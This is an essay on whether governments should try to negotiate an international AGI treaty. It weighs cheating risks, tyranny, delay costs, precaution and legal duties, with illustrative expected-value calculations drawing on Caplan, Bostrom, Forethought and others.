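If an open race carried a 20% risk of disaster and successful cheating on a treaty carried an 80% risk, an otherwise safe treaty would be worse than no treaty only if cheating had more than a 25% chance of success. If a tyrant's superintelligence were twice as bad as the disasters of an open race, that threshold would fall to 12.5%.

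These invented figures support the critic's argument when the gap is small or inspections are poor, but count against it when the gap is eight months and inspectors have a good chance of finding large projects. They also somewhat overstate the critic's case, because a cheat that has caught up has not yet built a superintelligence, and its rivals can resume work once they discover the cheating.

The leader's restraint would also slow rivals that copy its work. In *How to pace the US frontier*, AI Futures Project expects this effect even if only the United States slowed down. According to an article in Lawfare, Google published the transformer design in 2017, and OpenAI, then a small laboratory, used it to overtake Google. A treaty could reduce the remaining danger by delaying its limits until inspectors were working in every major member country.

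### Effort that might go elsewhere

Thierer warns that exaggerating a threat can divert attention and money from more deserving problems. Negotiating a treaty would take time from officials who could be writing national laws or improving computer security.

But much of the work a treaty would require, such as tracking chips, protecting models from theft and testing them, is work governments need to do whether or not they ever sign one. The think tank IFP recommends, in a long list of mostly domestic measures, that the United States use its AI dialogue with China to draft joint guidelines and prepare ways to check compliance. It notes that more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the American government in July 2026 to build the capacity to pace automated AI research through international coordination.

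The diversion would probably be worse after a weak treaty than during the negotiations, because a government under pressure from industry could cite the treaty as a reason to reject stricter laws at home. Negotiators could prevent some of this by stating that the treaty sets a minimum.

### Caplan's totalitarian threat

A regime able to stop any country from building AGI would need more power than any international body has had. In "The Totalitarian Threat", his chapter in Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan describes what could go wrong, and asks why twentieth-century totalitarian governments did not last longer. Stalin and Mao were very secure while they were starving millions, so misery did not bring these governments down. Nazi Germany fell because it lost a war. The Soviet Union and China changed when new leaders lost faith in the old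 system, largely because they could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier.

A totalitarian government could keep its officials loyal by shutting out foreign influence, but it would fall behind its neighbours. A totalitarian world government would have no neighbours, so its officials would have no better government to compare it with and no rival to fear.

Caplan estimates a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will arise within 1,000 years and last at least another 1,000. He lowers this to 0.1% if the number of independent countries does not fall, and raises it to 25% if only one country remains. He presents these figures as guesswork, and on the blog Econlib (2008) he told readers that if his chapter made them fear for their future, they were taking him too seriously.

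A treaty on AI chips would leave every member with its own government, but Caplan worries that a limited regime could grow. He imagines an environmental agency that gains the power to force countries to join and ends up running much of their economies. His figures imply that if an AGI regime made an eventual merger of all countries one percentage point more likely, it would make lasting tyranny about a quarter of a point more likely. That risk could be worth taking if the regime lowered the risk of extinction by several points, though Caplan suggests that an eternity of totalitarianism might be worse than extinction.

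He concedes that if humanity is otherwise doomed, "a small probability of totalitarianism is the lesser evil". He mainly objects that people have often overestimated dangers and then demanded enormous sacrifices to avert them. So his argument is strongest against people who think the risk from AGI is small.

Leaving AGI unregulated might not prevent tyranny either. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) argues that the first AGI project could become a world government if rapid progress gave it an overwhelming lead. Caplan thought no country could keep such a breakthrough to itself for long enough. The short gap between American and Chinese models supports his view so far, but a lead of even a few months could be decisive if AI greatly accelerated its own development.

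### Mistakes that nobody can escape

The Cato Institute's *A Cosmopolitan Case Against World Government*, by the law professor Ilya Somin, argues that people who suffered under a world government could not "vote with their feet" by moving elsewhere. Governments would also lose the chance to learn from a neighbour with better rules. If a global regime banned a kind of AI that was safe, no country could reveal the mistake by using that AI.

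However, competition between governments is better at correcting too much caution than too little. If one country wrongly allowed an uncontrollable superintelligence, there might be nobody left to learn from the mistake. That is a reason to set common limits on the most dangerous systems and let each country decide how its schools, hospitals and businesses use the rest.

### Bostrom's vulnerable world

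In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that discovers it. In one of his examples, anyone can make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and batteries. If even one person in a million wanted to use such a bomb, punishing them afterwards would be useless. Governments would need to be able to stop people before they act, which Bostrom calls preventive policing.

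A different kind of black ball, Bostrom's term for a technology that could destroy civilization, might tempt governments themselves to use it, for example by letting whichever country attacked first win safely. Surveillance of citizens would not solve that problem, and Bostrom thinks only strong global governance could solve it reliably.

Nick Bostrom's "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" illustrates extreme preventive policing with a "High-tech Panopticon". Everyone would wear a tag with cameras and microphones, AI would look for suspicious behaviour in the recordings, and officers would decide whether to intervene. At $140 per person a year, the system would cost less than 1% of the world's economic output.

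Bostrom says that the possibility of black balls is one reason to strengthen surveillance and global governance, but he does not say whether it outweighs the reasons against. Readers sometimes mistake this for a recommendation. A commenter on *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an online essay critical of Bostrom, objected that the essay treated him as advocating positions that he only analyses. Bostrom warns that if a harmful ideology captured a world government, it might never allow anyone to try an alternative. Even an unused surveillance system would risk "turnkey totalitarianism", since a later government could switch it on. The global body he has in mind would need to solve only the gravest problems between states, without making them cooperate on everything else.

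For now, mainly governments and large companies can develop AGI, because it takes a big data centre. Inspectors can count the chips there without monitoring people's homes. But if the compute needed keeps falling threefold a year, within ten years a single H100 will be enough for a training run that takes 32,000 of them today. Governments that wanted to hold capabilities at the same level would then have to monitor ordinary computers or let the protection lapse. This is the best reason to reject the fourth premise as applied to a permanent ban, but it is a much weaker objection to limits that last a few years.

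### A joint AGI project

Some people would rather have governments build AGI together. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) tentatively favours a project founded by the United States and eight allies, including Britain, Japan and the Netherlands. Its members would ban frontier training anywhere else.

The United States would have 52% of the votes, enough to decide most matters alone. Major decisions, such as which values to give the AI, would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders. To stop the United States from seizing the project, leaders of every founding country would have access to switches that could shut down the data centres, and each country would hold part of the encrypted model.

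These checks are better than leaving one president in charge. Forethought still worries about bureaucracy, poor decisions and concentrated power. It is least sure that the project would be better than well-regulated private companies. The project would also fund training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than companies would otherwise attempt. Forethought admits that this would bring AGI sooner, but thinks the extra control would be worth it. That trade is risky, because sharing authority among nine governments does not help if none of them can control the AGI.

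### What delay would cost

About 170,000 people die every day. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, argues that superintelligence could save many such lives by curing diseases and ageing. He compares building it to risky surgery for a patient who will otherwise die. In his simplest model, people have 40 years left on average. A successful superintelligence would raise this to 1,400 years by keeping everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old. If x is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone, launching it now increases average life expectancy when

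(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

or when x is below about 97%. If a successful launch added only 20 years, the break-even risk would fall to 33%.

This formula compares launching immediately with never launching, but many treaty supporters want to wait until AI is safer. When Bostrom includes that option, the best delay is usually less than ten years. He also warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

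Roughly 62 million people, or about 0.75% of the world's population, die each year. Even if AGI would have saved all of them, delaying it by a year would save more of the people now alive than would die because of the delay, provided it lowered the risk of extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points. Early years of safety research might well achieve that, but each further year of delay would have to bring a similar reduction.

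Bostrom's calculation in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* leaves out people not yet born. Anyone who counts the future generations that extinction would prevent should accept longer delays. In *Full Speed Ahead*, Haggstrom reads the paper as a case for accelerating AI and calls that position abhorrent. A reply in the paper's online discussion defends studying the interests of existing people as one part of a more complex moral view.

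The harm a regime does also depends on what it stops. Scher and colleagues would preserve access to current AI, so patients would keep today's tools but might wait longer for new cures. Gan considers a harsher policy in which a company first puts all its computing power into safety research. Its customers would lose all the value they would have gained in the first two years and 13% over five years. In return, the risk of catastrophe would fall from 75%, an illustrative figure, to 8%. If safety research were as productive as the main scenario assumes, seven and a half months would be enough to meet the regulator's limit on danger, and the five-year loss could be as low as 4.1%.

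Thierer argues that blocking innovation could itself create existential risks by depriving people of technologies that protect them from other dangers. That is a good reason to exempt narrower systems for medicine and disease monitoring, but a weaker objection to a temporary pause on general systems. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project defended such a pause to Semafor as a way to secure AI's benefits.

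### Fairness to poorer countries

A freeze could leave poorer countries permanently dependent on foreign AI. For example, a country with few chips that stayed outside the MIRI draft's coalition would have to rent AI services from abroad, and the provider could raise the price or cut off access during a dispute. Governments that accepted the unequal terms of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty have good reason to be wary of a similar bargain.

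A limit on training does not by itself keep countries that are behind in AI from catching up. If all countries could train models up to the same size, those behind could catch up, which is much harder in a race. Most poorer countries already depend on foreign AI, and the gap might grow without a treaty. Whether a treaty would narrow it depends mostly on who gets chips and on what terms.

Forethought would reserve 10% of its project's shares for countries that agreed not to train frontier models. Half of those shares would be divided equally among the countries and half by population. A country with 1% of the world's people would therefore get less than 0.1% of the project, but would need 1% for a board seat. Forethought calls its choice of founders unjust to most of the world's population, but thinks a more representative project may not be feasible.

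### Safeguards and their price

A regime that inspected large data centres for a few years would have far less power than one that policed every computer indefinitely. Members could restrict its power further, but some restrictions would make cheating easier.

| Safeguard | Danger it reduces | Loss of protection |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow mandate over chips and large training runs | Officials extending their powers | Small now, larger as training needs fewer chips |
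| Expiry dates | Temporary powers becoming permanent | Large if the limits on training also expire |
| Divided control | One country taking over | Large if a suspect can veto an inspection |
| Right of exit | Members trapped in an oppressive regime | Very large if a country can leave and resume training |
| Shared access to safe systems | Dependence and resentment | Small if providers can monitor use |

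If limits on training ended on a known date, companies could stockpile chips and start racing as soon as it arrived. It would be safer to keep the limits and basic inspections until members agreed on replacements, and to let any emergency powers lapse unless members renewed them. Forethought's proposed project would run on interim terms until five years after AGI or until 2045, whichever came first. By then, whoever controlled the project might be strong enough to ignore the deadline.

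Divided control works best when it applies to new powers. The United States and China could each have a veto over any extension of the regime's mandate, but neither should be able to block an inspection of its own data centres. Bostrom suggests designing surveillance to operate only with the permission of several independent parties and to show officials only what they need to know. Inspectors could apply the same idea by checking what a data centre is doing without reading its customers' files, with little loss of safety.

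The right of exit is the hardest safeguard to reconcile with protection, because one departing country could endanger all the others. But Caplan's argument requires free countries to survive as an example to the rest, and they can do so without the freedom to build superintelligence. A country could keep its own elections, courts and press, and leave any joint project it disliked, while still obeying the limits on training.

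Sharing safe systems would make countries less eager to leave the regime. If they used the systems online, the provider could look for misuse but could also cut a country off. Giving each country a copy of the model would end that dependence, but nobody could take the copy back if it proved dangerous. Monitored data centres in member countries would be a reasonable compromise. A government could keep its services running during a political dispute, and inspectors could still see whether anyone was using the chips for a banned training run.

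## Whether high stakes justify an attempt that may fail

Someone could accept the first four premises and still expect an AGI treaty to fail. According to the fifth premise, governments should try anyway, because the stakes are so high that a real chance of reducing the risk is reason enough. People argued about almost the same premise after 1945, when the danger was nuclear war and the proposed remedy was a world government.

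### World government after 1945

In November 1945 Albert Einstein proposed in *The Atlantic Monthly* that the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union form a world government and give it their military forces. He admitted it might become a tyranny, but he feared another war more. The philosopher Bertrand Russell also thought civilization would not survive unless a single authority controlled the major weapons. He wanted the United States to press the Soviet Union to join while only the United States had the bomb, even at the risk of war.

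The American theologian Reinhold Niebuhr had described the two sides of this debate before the bomb existed, dividing the people planning the postwar order into idealists, who wanted one world government, and realists, who doubted that it was possible (Niebuhr, 1942). Later, in *The Children of Light and the Children of Darkness*, he called a world community mankind's "final possibility and impossibility". In his 1949 essay "The Illusion of World Government", he rejected the idealists' position. He argued that needing a government does not create the community it would have to rest on, and that laws and police can strengthen people's loyalty to one another but cannot create it. He also doubted that fear of destruction would be enough, because peoples had often united against a common enemy but never because they feared each other.

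Hans Morgenthau, the best-known American theorist of power politics, thought a world state was both necessary and out of reach. In Speer's (1968) summary of his view, permanent peace requires a world state, which requires a world community, which can form only if diplomats first reduce tensions between countries. According to *Echoes of a Forgotten Past*, Speer thought this inconsistent because Morgenthau described states as driven by a lust for power, yet expected them to gradually form a moral community through talks. Rösch is more sympathetic, and reads Morgenthau as wanting to get beyond the nation state but knowing that a world state was unattainable in the foreseeable future.

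Eighty years later there is no world government, and the great powers have not fought a nuclear war. So far, Russell and Einstein have been wrong to treat these as the only two possibilities. But survival is weak evidence that the danger was small. If the chance of nuclear war had been 1% every year since the first Soviet test in 1949, the world would have had a 46% chance of reaching 2026 without one.

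Niebuhr was right that the need for a world government would not produce one, but institutions can do more to build a community than he allowed. In 1951, six years after the war, France, West Germany and four of their neighbours agreed to put their coal and steel industries under a common authority, and much of their later trust came from working together. They also had a common enemy in the Soviet Union, which fits his remark about fear. Supporters of an AGI treaty can argue that a system beyond anyone's control would also be a common enemy, unlike the bomb, which always belonged to somebody.

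Morgenthau's advice has held up best, because rivals who could never have shared a government negotiated a hotline, a partial test ban and limits on missiles. An agreement to count AI chips requires much less shared loyalty than a government that taxes people and commands an army. The failure to establish a world government is therefore only weak evidence against such an agreement.

### What "ought implies can" rules out

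Philosophers often say that "ought" implies "can", meaning that nobody has a duty to do what they cannot do. A paramedic has no duty to revive someone who died yesterday, but should attempt resuscitation when a person's heart has just stopped in the street, even though only about one such patient in ten survives. A low chance of success may make an attempt unwise if trying takes a lot of resources or does harm, but it does not remove the duty as impossibility does.

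Some goals for an AGI treaty are impossible, such as detecting every dangerous idea a researcher has, and governments cannot have a duty to achieve them. An agreement between the United States and China to limit large training runs is possible, though unlikely at present. It is unlikely in large part because the people in power do not want it, and their unwillingness does not excuse them, just as a debtor who has the money still owes it when he refuses to pay.

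Leaders' unwillingness to sign a treaty limits what other governments can have a duty to do. Norway cannot make an American president sign a treaty, so it cannot have a duty to bring one about, but it can draft a text or pay for research on inspections. Even the United States cannot conclude a treaty alone, but it can make China a serious offer.

It is hard to say whether governments should take their own likely failings into account. In 1986 the philosophers Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter described Professor Procrastinate, who is the best person to review a book but would never finish the review if he accepted. Some philosophers say he should accept because he could write it, while others say he should decline because he would not. A government that would sign an AGI treaty and then relax its own safety rules is in the professor's position. Its citizens can fairly demand that it sign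 and keep the rules, but an adviser deciding whether to recommend talks has to plan for what the government will probably do.

What governments want can also change quickly. In 1949 more than 100 members of the US House of Representatives sponsored a resolution to make world federation a goal of American foreign policy. The movement for federation lost most of its support after the Korean War began the next year. Lovin writes in *Grand Illusions and Modest Proposal* that by 1955 the Cold War was in the background of every discussion of foreign affairs, and people could debate world government in terms of its effect on American prestige.

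### A rule for deciding whether to try

If an attempt is possible but may fail, its likely benefits have to outweigh its likely harms. We can write this as

p × q × r > h + c.

Here p is the existential risk without a regime, q is the chance that the attempt produces a working regime, r is the share of p that such a regime would remove, h is the existential risk that the attempt adds, and c is the attempt's other costs, converted into the same units.

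Suppose the existential risk from AGI is 5%, an attempt at global governance has a 10% chance of working, and a working regime would halve the risk. The attempt would then reduce the risk by 5% × 10% × 50%, or 0.25 percentage points, on average. The table shows how this reduction changes with different guesses.

| Risk without a regime (p) | Chance of a working regime (q) | Share of risk removed (r) | Gain, in percentage points |
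|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 50% | 0.25 |
| 20% | 10% | 50% | 1 |
| 0.4% | 10% | 50% | 0.02 |
| 5% | 1% | 50% | 0.025 |
| 5% | 10% | 10% | 0.05 |

With about 8.3 billion people alive, a quarter-point reduction in risk is equivalent to saving roughly 21 million lives on average. The financial cost is small by comparison. Suppose governments spent $10 billion on negotiations and inspections that could otherwise have saved a life for every $5,000, as some of the best health charities do. They would forgo saving two million lives, equivalent to about 0.024 points. Delaying cures could lead to more deaths than that, but only if the attempt succeeded. If AGI would have prevented one death in ten, the deaths from a three-year pause would be equivalent to about 0.22 points, and a 10% chance of such a pause would be equivalent to about 0.02.

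Any existential risk that the attempt adds is much more important. Suppose the talks have a 30% chance of producing a weak treaty, and such a treaty raises the risk by one percentage point because people rely on it too much. The attempt would then add an expected 0.3 points of risk, more than the 0.25 it removes, so governments should not make the attempt.

Raising the stakes cannot rescue the attempt in that case. If V is how bad an existential catastrophe would be and C is the ordinary cost of trying, the rule becomes

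V × (p × q × r − h) > C.

People who care about future generations will place a very high value on preventing an existential catastrophe, which makes the financial cost of attempting global governance almost irrelevant. But if the attempt adds more existential risk than it removes, placing a higher value on prevention only makes the attempt look worse. Supporters who say that nothing could matter more than extinction therefore have a good answer to objections about money, but they have not yet answered the objection that global governance could lead to permanent tyranny.

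It also matters whether the added danger would come from success or failure. A global regime could become a tyranny only if it were set up, so a low chance of success also makes that danger less likely. If all the added risk came from success, q would scale the benefit and the added risk equally and so cancel out. Ignoring ordinary costs, the attempt would then be worthwhile as long as a working regime added less than 2.5 points of risk, however small q was. But a failed attempt could also do harm, and the chance of failure is 90%. If failed talks raised the risk by 0.3 points, they would add 0.27 points on average, enough to cancel the gain.

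People who doubt that a treaty would work should care most about the consequences of failure. If two governments spend a year designing inspections and then fail to agree, they have lost little and may have learned something. If one of them stops its own developers before any inspections exist, or threatens war unless the other signs, failure could be disastrous.

None of these numbers is reliable. Halving all three guesses in the main example reduces the gain to 0.03 points, and doubling them raises it to 2. Governments can learn more by starting small. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* notes that states almost never begin by negotiating a comprehensive regime. UN Today wrote in July 2026 that a binding global regime "isn't imminent", but that the major powers might realistically agree on risk categories, standards for testing models and ways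 to report incidents. Such steps would remove little risk directly, but if they raised the chance of a working treaty from 10% to 12%, the gain from that alone would be 0.05 points.

### Tiny chances of enormous harm

Multiplying probabilities by stakes can lead to absurd conclusions. In a story by Bostrom, an unarmed mugger asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to use magic powers to reward him with an astronomical number of happy days. Pascal thinks the mugger is almost certainly lying. But however small a chance Pascal gives the promise, the mugger can offer a reward so large that, by this calculation, Pascal should hand over the wallet.

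Arguments about extinction can go wrong when they multiply tiny probabilities by enormous stakes, because this can justify opposite conclusions. In 2013 Bostrom took 10¹⁶ as a conservative figure for the number of people who could live in the future if humanity survives. Reducing the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would then be worth 100 million lives, and almost any AGI treaty would be worth attempting. But a critic could use the same calculation to argue against ever opening an incident-reporting office, by claiming that it has a one-in-100-million chance of growing into a permanent tyranny.

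Ignoring very small probabilities is a simple remedy, but it can hide a large danger that has been divided into small pieces. The French naturalist Buffon suggested in the 18th century that people could treat a chance below one in 10,000 as zero. If 1,000 training runs each carried a one-in-20,000 chance of catastrophe, a regulator who applied this rule to each run would ignore them all, but together they would carry a risk of nearly 5%. Modest yearly risks also add up. *Endangering Humanity* (McKinnon, 2017) mentions that the Stern Review, a British government report on climate change, assumed a 0.1% chance of human extinction each year, which comes to about 9.5% over a century.

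The probability in the main example is far larger than those in Pascal's mugging. A gain of 0.25 percentage points is a one-in-400 chance of preventing a catastrophe, and the Dutch have built sea defences against storms they expect once in 10,000 years. The comparison to the mugging would be fair for someone who puts the chance of an AGI catastrophe at one in a billion, but few of the researchers and forecasters who have given estimates put it close to that low.

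A better objection is that nobody has measured the 5%. McKinnon borrows a test from the philosopher Henry Shue for cases where we cannot give an exact probability. Shue thinks we should set aside the exact odds if the possible loss is massive, its likelihood is significant, and prevention would not cost too much. The likelihood counts as significant if we understand well how the loss would happen and the conditions for it are building up.

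AGI clearly meets the condition about loss. Growing capability and the break-ins of 2026 suggest that the conditions for a catastrophe are building up. But we understand the process only in part, because nobody has shown how a system would go from hacking computers to permanent control. McKinnon herself puts AI among the technological dangers for which we have far less evidence and theory than for climate change. Inspection research and incident reporting easily meet the condition about cost, but a worldwide ban might not. Shue's test therefore supports preparing for a treaty more clearly than it supports the strictest treaties.

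### When precaution forbids everything

Lawyers usually make a similar argument through the precautionary principle. Its best-known version, in the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment, says that when serious or irreversible damage threatens, governments should not postpone cost-effective measures because of scientific uncertainty. A year earlier, a diplomat from Vanuatu had argued for the principle on behalf of island states, saying they could not wait for conclusive evidence on climate change because "the proof, we fear, will kill us."

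Martin and Kelly (2025), in *The Global Risk in Trump’s AI Action Plan*, accept that AGI may be unlikely in the next few decades and that checking and enforcing an agreement would be extremely difficult, but conclude that governments should still build a regime because the possible harm is so great. They want a narrow treaty on the conditions under which companies develop frontier models, with duties to report and accept verification. They hope this will be easier to agree on because it would leave most of the AI industry alone. They are also encouraged that 189 states have joined the Biological Weapons Convention. But the Soviet Union ran a secret biological weapons programme after joining, so the convention is a poor model for any rule that a single violator could make useless.

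In *Laws of Fear* (2005), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein identified the main problem with strong versions of the precautionary principle: they threaten to be paralysing, "forbidding regulation, inaction, and every step in between". Applied to AGI, the principle would forbid building it, because it might kill everyone. It would also forbid delaying AGI, because people might die of diseases it could have cured, and creating a body strong enough to stop it, because that body might become a tyranny.

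Druzin, Boute and Ramsden reply in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (*Michigan Journal of International Law*, 2025) that Sunstein makes an exception for catastrophes. His "Anti-Catastrophe Principle" allows regulators a large margin of safety when a danger is potentially catastrophic and nobody can give its probability, as long as they choose the cheapest effective measures. This is a good reply to critics such as John McGinnis, who thinks that the benefits of AI are certain, that the existential danger is speculative, and that regulators should wait until they know more. The reply does not help when the measure itself might lead to a catastrophe.

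Another approach is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner defends this when nobody has reliable probabilities, some options could end in disaster, and people care little about gains beyond a safe minimum. But many people care a great deal about the benefits AGI might bring, especially if they are old or ill. The worst outcome of a global regime might also be as bad as extinction, or include extinction if the regime failed. In that case, comparing worst outcomes gives no answer, and we still have to estimate which danger is more likely.

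Precaution is still useful for choosing between kinds of attempt. It favours reversible steps, such as an extendable two-year pause, over irreversible ones, such as building a superintelligence or giving one organisation permanent control of all computing.

### Whether states already have a legal duty

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden go further and argue that international law already requires states to regulate AI's existential risk. They first claim that precaution is now a general principle of international law, which applies to dangerous technologies as well as the environment. They also rely on the right to life in the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the covenant, says governments must protect people from reasonably foreseeable threats to life, even if nobody has died yet. The duty covers dangers from private companies, and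 a government can also be responsible for harm that activities on its territory cause abroad.

Druzin and colleagues conclude that states must assess the risk and pass laws on licensing, security and supervision. They also conclude that states have a duty to cooperate. In 2001, in a dispute between Ireland and Britain over a nuclear fuel plant, the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea held that "prudence and caution" required the two countries to share information about the risks and work out how to deal with them.

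No human rights treaty mentions AGI, but that is not a serious obstacle. As Just Security points out, the International Court of Justice has held that the law on the use of force covers all weapons, whatever technology they use. The legal status of precaution is much more doubtful. In 2006 a World Trade Organization panel found that no international court had authoritatively recognised it as a general principle of law. The legal scholar Arie Trouwborst thought in 2007 that it applied only to the environment. In 2019 James Crawford, then a judge at the International Court of Justice, described a reading under which precaution permits governments to regulate an uncertain danger but does not require them to.

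Case law on the right to life also offers less support than Druzin and colleagues suggest. The European Court of Human Rights has said that police must protect a particular person when they know, or should know, of a "real and immediate risk" to that person's life. Druzin and colleagues argue that newer decisions go beyond immediate threats, and cite a 2022 case in which Torres Strait islanders complained that Australia was not protecting them from rising seas. The Human Rights Committee considered dangers 10 to 15 years away but found no violation of the right to life, partly because Australia still had time to act. A government could argue that it also has time to act on AGI, unless the evidence showed that time was running out.

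Public warnings from the people who build AI make it harder for governments to call the danger unforeseeable. On 16 September, four days after Amodei's essay, Koh and Walton (2026) argued in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders' Wakeup Call* that urgent international legal efforts to regulate AI are needed in response to company leaders' warnings. Harold Koh advised a government on such duties as the US State Department's chief lawyer. But even if new legal efforts are needed, governments are not necessarily breaking the law already.

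Just Security's *Governing AI Agents Globally* is more cautious than Druzin and colleagues. It says international law "arguably" requires states to take care when they let companies develop and deploy AI agents. But states are usually responsible only for harm they could have foreseen, so they might escape responsibility when an agent does something unpredictable. International law also has no central enforcer, and disputes between the great powers often prevent the Security Council from acting.

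The duty is weakest for the two countries that matter most. China signed the covenant in 1998 but has never ratified it. The United States ratified it but has long maintained that it covers only people on American territory. Druzin and colleagues can answer that the right to life also binds states as customary law, but neither government is likely to let an international court decide the question.

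A legal duty could still influence governments that obey their own courts. In 2019 the Dutch Supreme Court cited human rights law, including the right to life, in ordering the government to cut greenhouse gas emissions by at least 25% from 1990 levels by the end of 2020. A similar ruling on AI might require a government to assess the danger and regulate its own companies, but it could not create a treaty. Druzin and colleagues leave open what form regulation should take.

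McKinnon proposes a new crime of "postericide", which people would commit if they intentionally or recklessly did something likely to bring humanity close to extinction. This could make company executives and government officials personally liable. But it is only a proposal, and neither the United States nor China belongs to the International Criminal Court.

### Whether governments are obliged to try

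With the numbers in the main example, an attempt is worthwhile if it adds little danger. Drafting a treaty, researching inspections and sharing incident reports easily meet that condition. A binding limit on training could meet it if inspectors were ready before the limit took effect. A demand that one side stop first, with no way to check the other, probably would not meet it.

The moral case for an obligation is better than the legal one. Most people think someone who can greatly reduce a danger to others with little sacrifice should do so. The duty is stronger for those who create the danger, and American and Chinese companies are building most of the AI systems in question. Their governments therefore have more of a duty to act than Norway's, because they would be restraining a threat from their own territory as well as helping the rest of the world.

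Governments that dismiss the danger are not automatically excused. In 1877 the mathematician William Clifford described a shipowner who persuades himself that his old ship is safe and sends it to sea, where it sinks with everyone aboard. Clifford thought the owner was guilty even if his belief was sincere, because he had suppressed his doubts instead of having the ship inspected. A president who calls the existential threat a hoax without having anyone examine it carefully is in much the same position. A president who had it examined carefully and still found the risk negligible would have a much better excuse.

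Such a duty requires the United States and China to investigate the danger, prepare ways to check an agreement and offer to hold back if the other does. It doesn't require either country to stop alone, since that might let a less careful rival take the lead, or to accept a treaty it has good reason to think would make things worse.

### Imposing rules on states that refuse

Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty cannot bind a state that has not consented to it. The UN Charter allows a state to use force only in self-defence or with the Security Council's permission. The Council, however, can impose rules on all UN members without their individual consent. In 2004 it required them to pass laws to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from terrorists. It could also require them to regulate large AI training runs, but any of its five permanent members could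 veto the resolution, including the United States and China, which would most need to obey it.

Yudkowsky's argument about danger to bystanders applies whether or not the people creating the danger consent to being stopped, just as police do not need a driver's permission to stop him from racing through a crowded street.

Deciding who should enforce a ban is difficult because the governments most able to do it have AI companies of their own and would benefit from closing a rival's. They could also be wrong about a violation. In 2003 the United States and Britain invaded Iraq largely because of weapons programmes that investigators later found it no longer had. Rules for unwilling states would be much easier to defend if the enforcers obeyed the same limits and an independent body had to confirm a violation before anyone acted. The states affected should also have a say in writing the rules.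 An opinion article in Singapore Law Watch defends the UN's slow Global Dialogue because it gives every country a seat, which no club of powerful states can do. A forum of nearly 200 countries would be too slow for emergencies, but it could approve the rules in advance.

Whether a risky attempt is justified also depends on the kind of pressure used. Countries that refuse to sell AI chips to a state outside the treaty are mostly withholding their own goods, and they can resume sales if they turn out to be wrong. Bombing a data centre kills people and could start a war. Suppose a secret project carries a 4% risk of existential catastrophe and a strike has an even chance of stopping it. The strike would then reduce the risk by two percentage points. But if the project's owner has nuclear weapons, and the strike has a 20% chance of starting a nuclear war that in turn has a 10% chance of permanently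 ruining civilization, the strike also adds two points of risk. That cancels the reduction, even without counting the people who would die in a nuclear war that humanity survived.

A strike might be easier to justify against a weaker state whose project was clearly about to cause a catastrophe, once every other measure had failed. But the five premises show only that an attempt at common rules is worthwhile, so they do not justify a general right to attack states that refuse inspection. Russell came to reject threats of war. In 1955, after the Soviet Union had tested a hydrogen bomb, he and Einstein issued a manifesto urging governments to settle all their disputes peacefully. If Washington had followed his earlier advice, it might have started a war in the 1940s to prevent a nuclear war that has still not happened.
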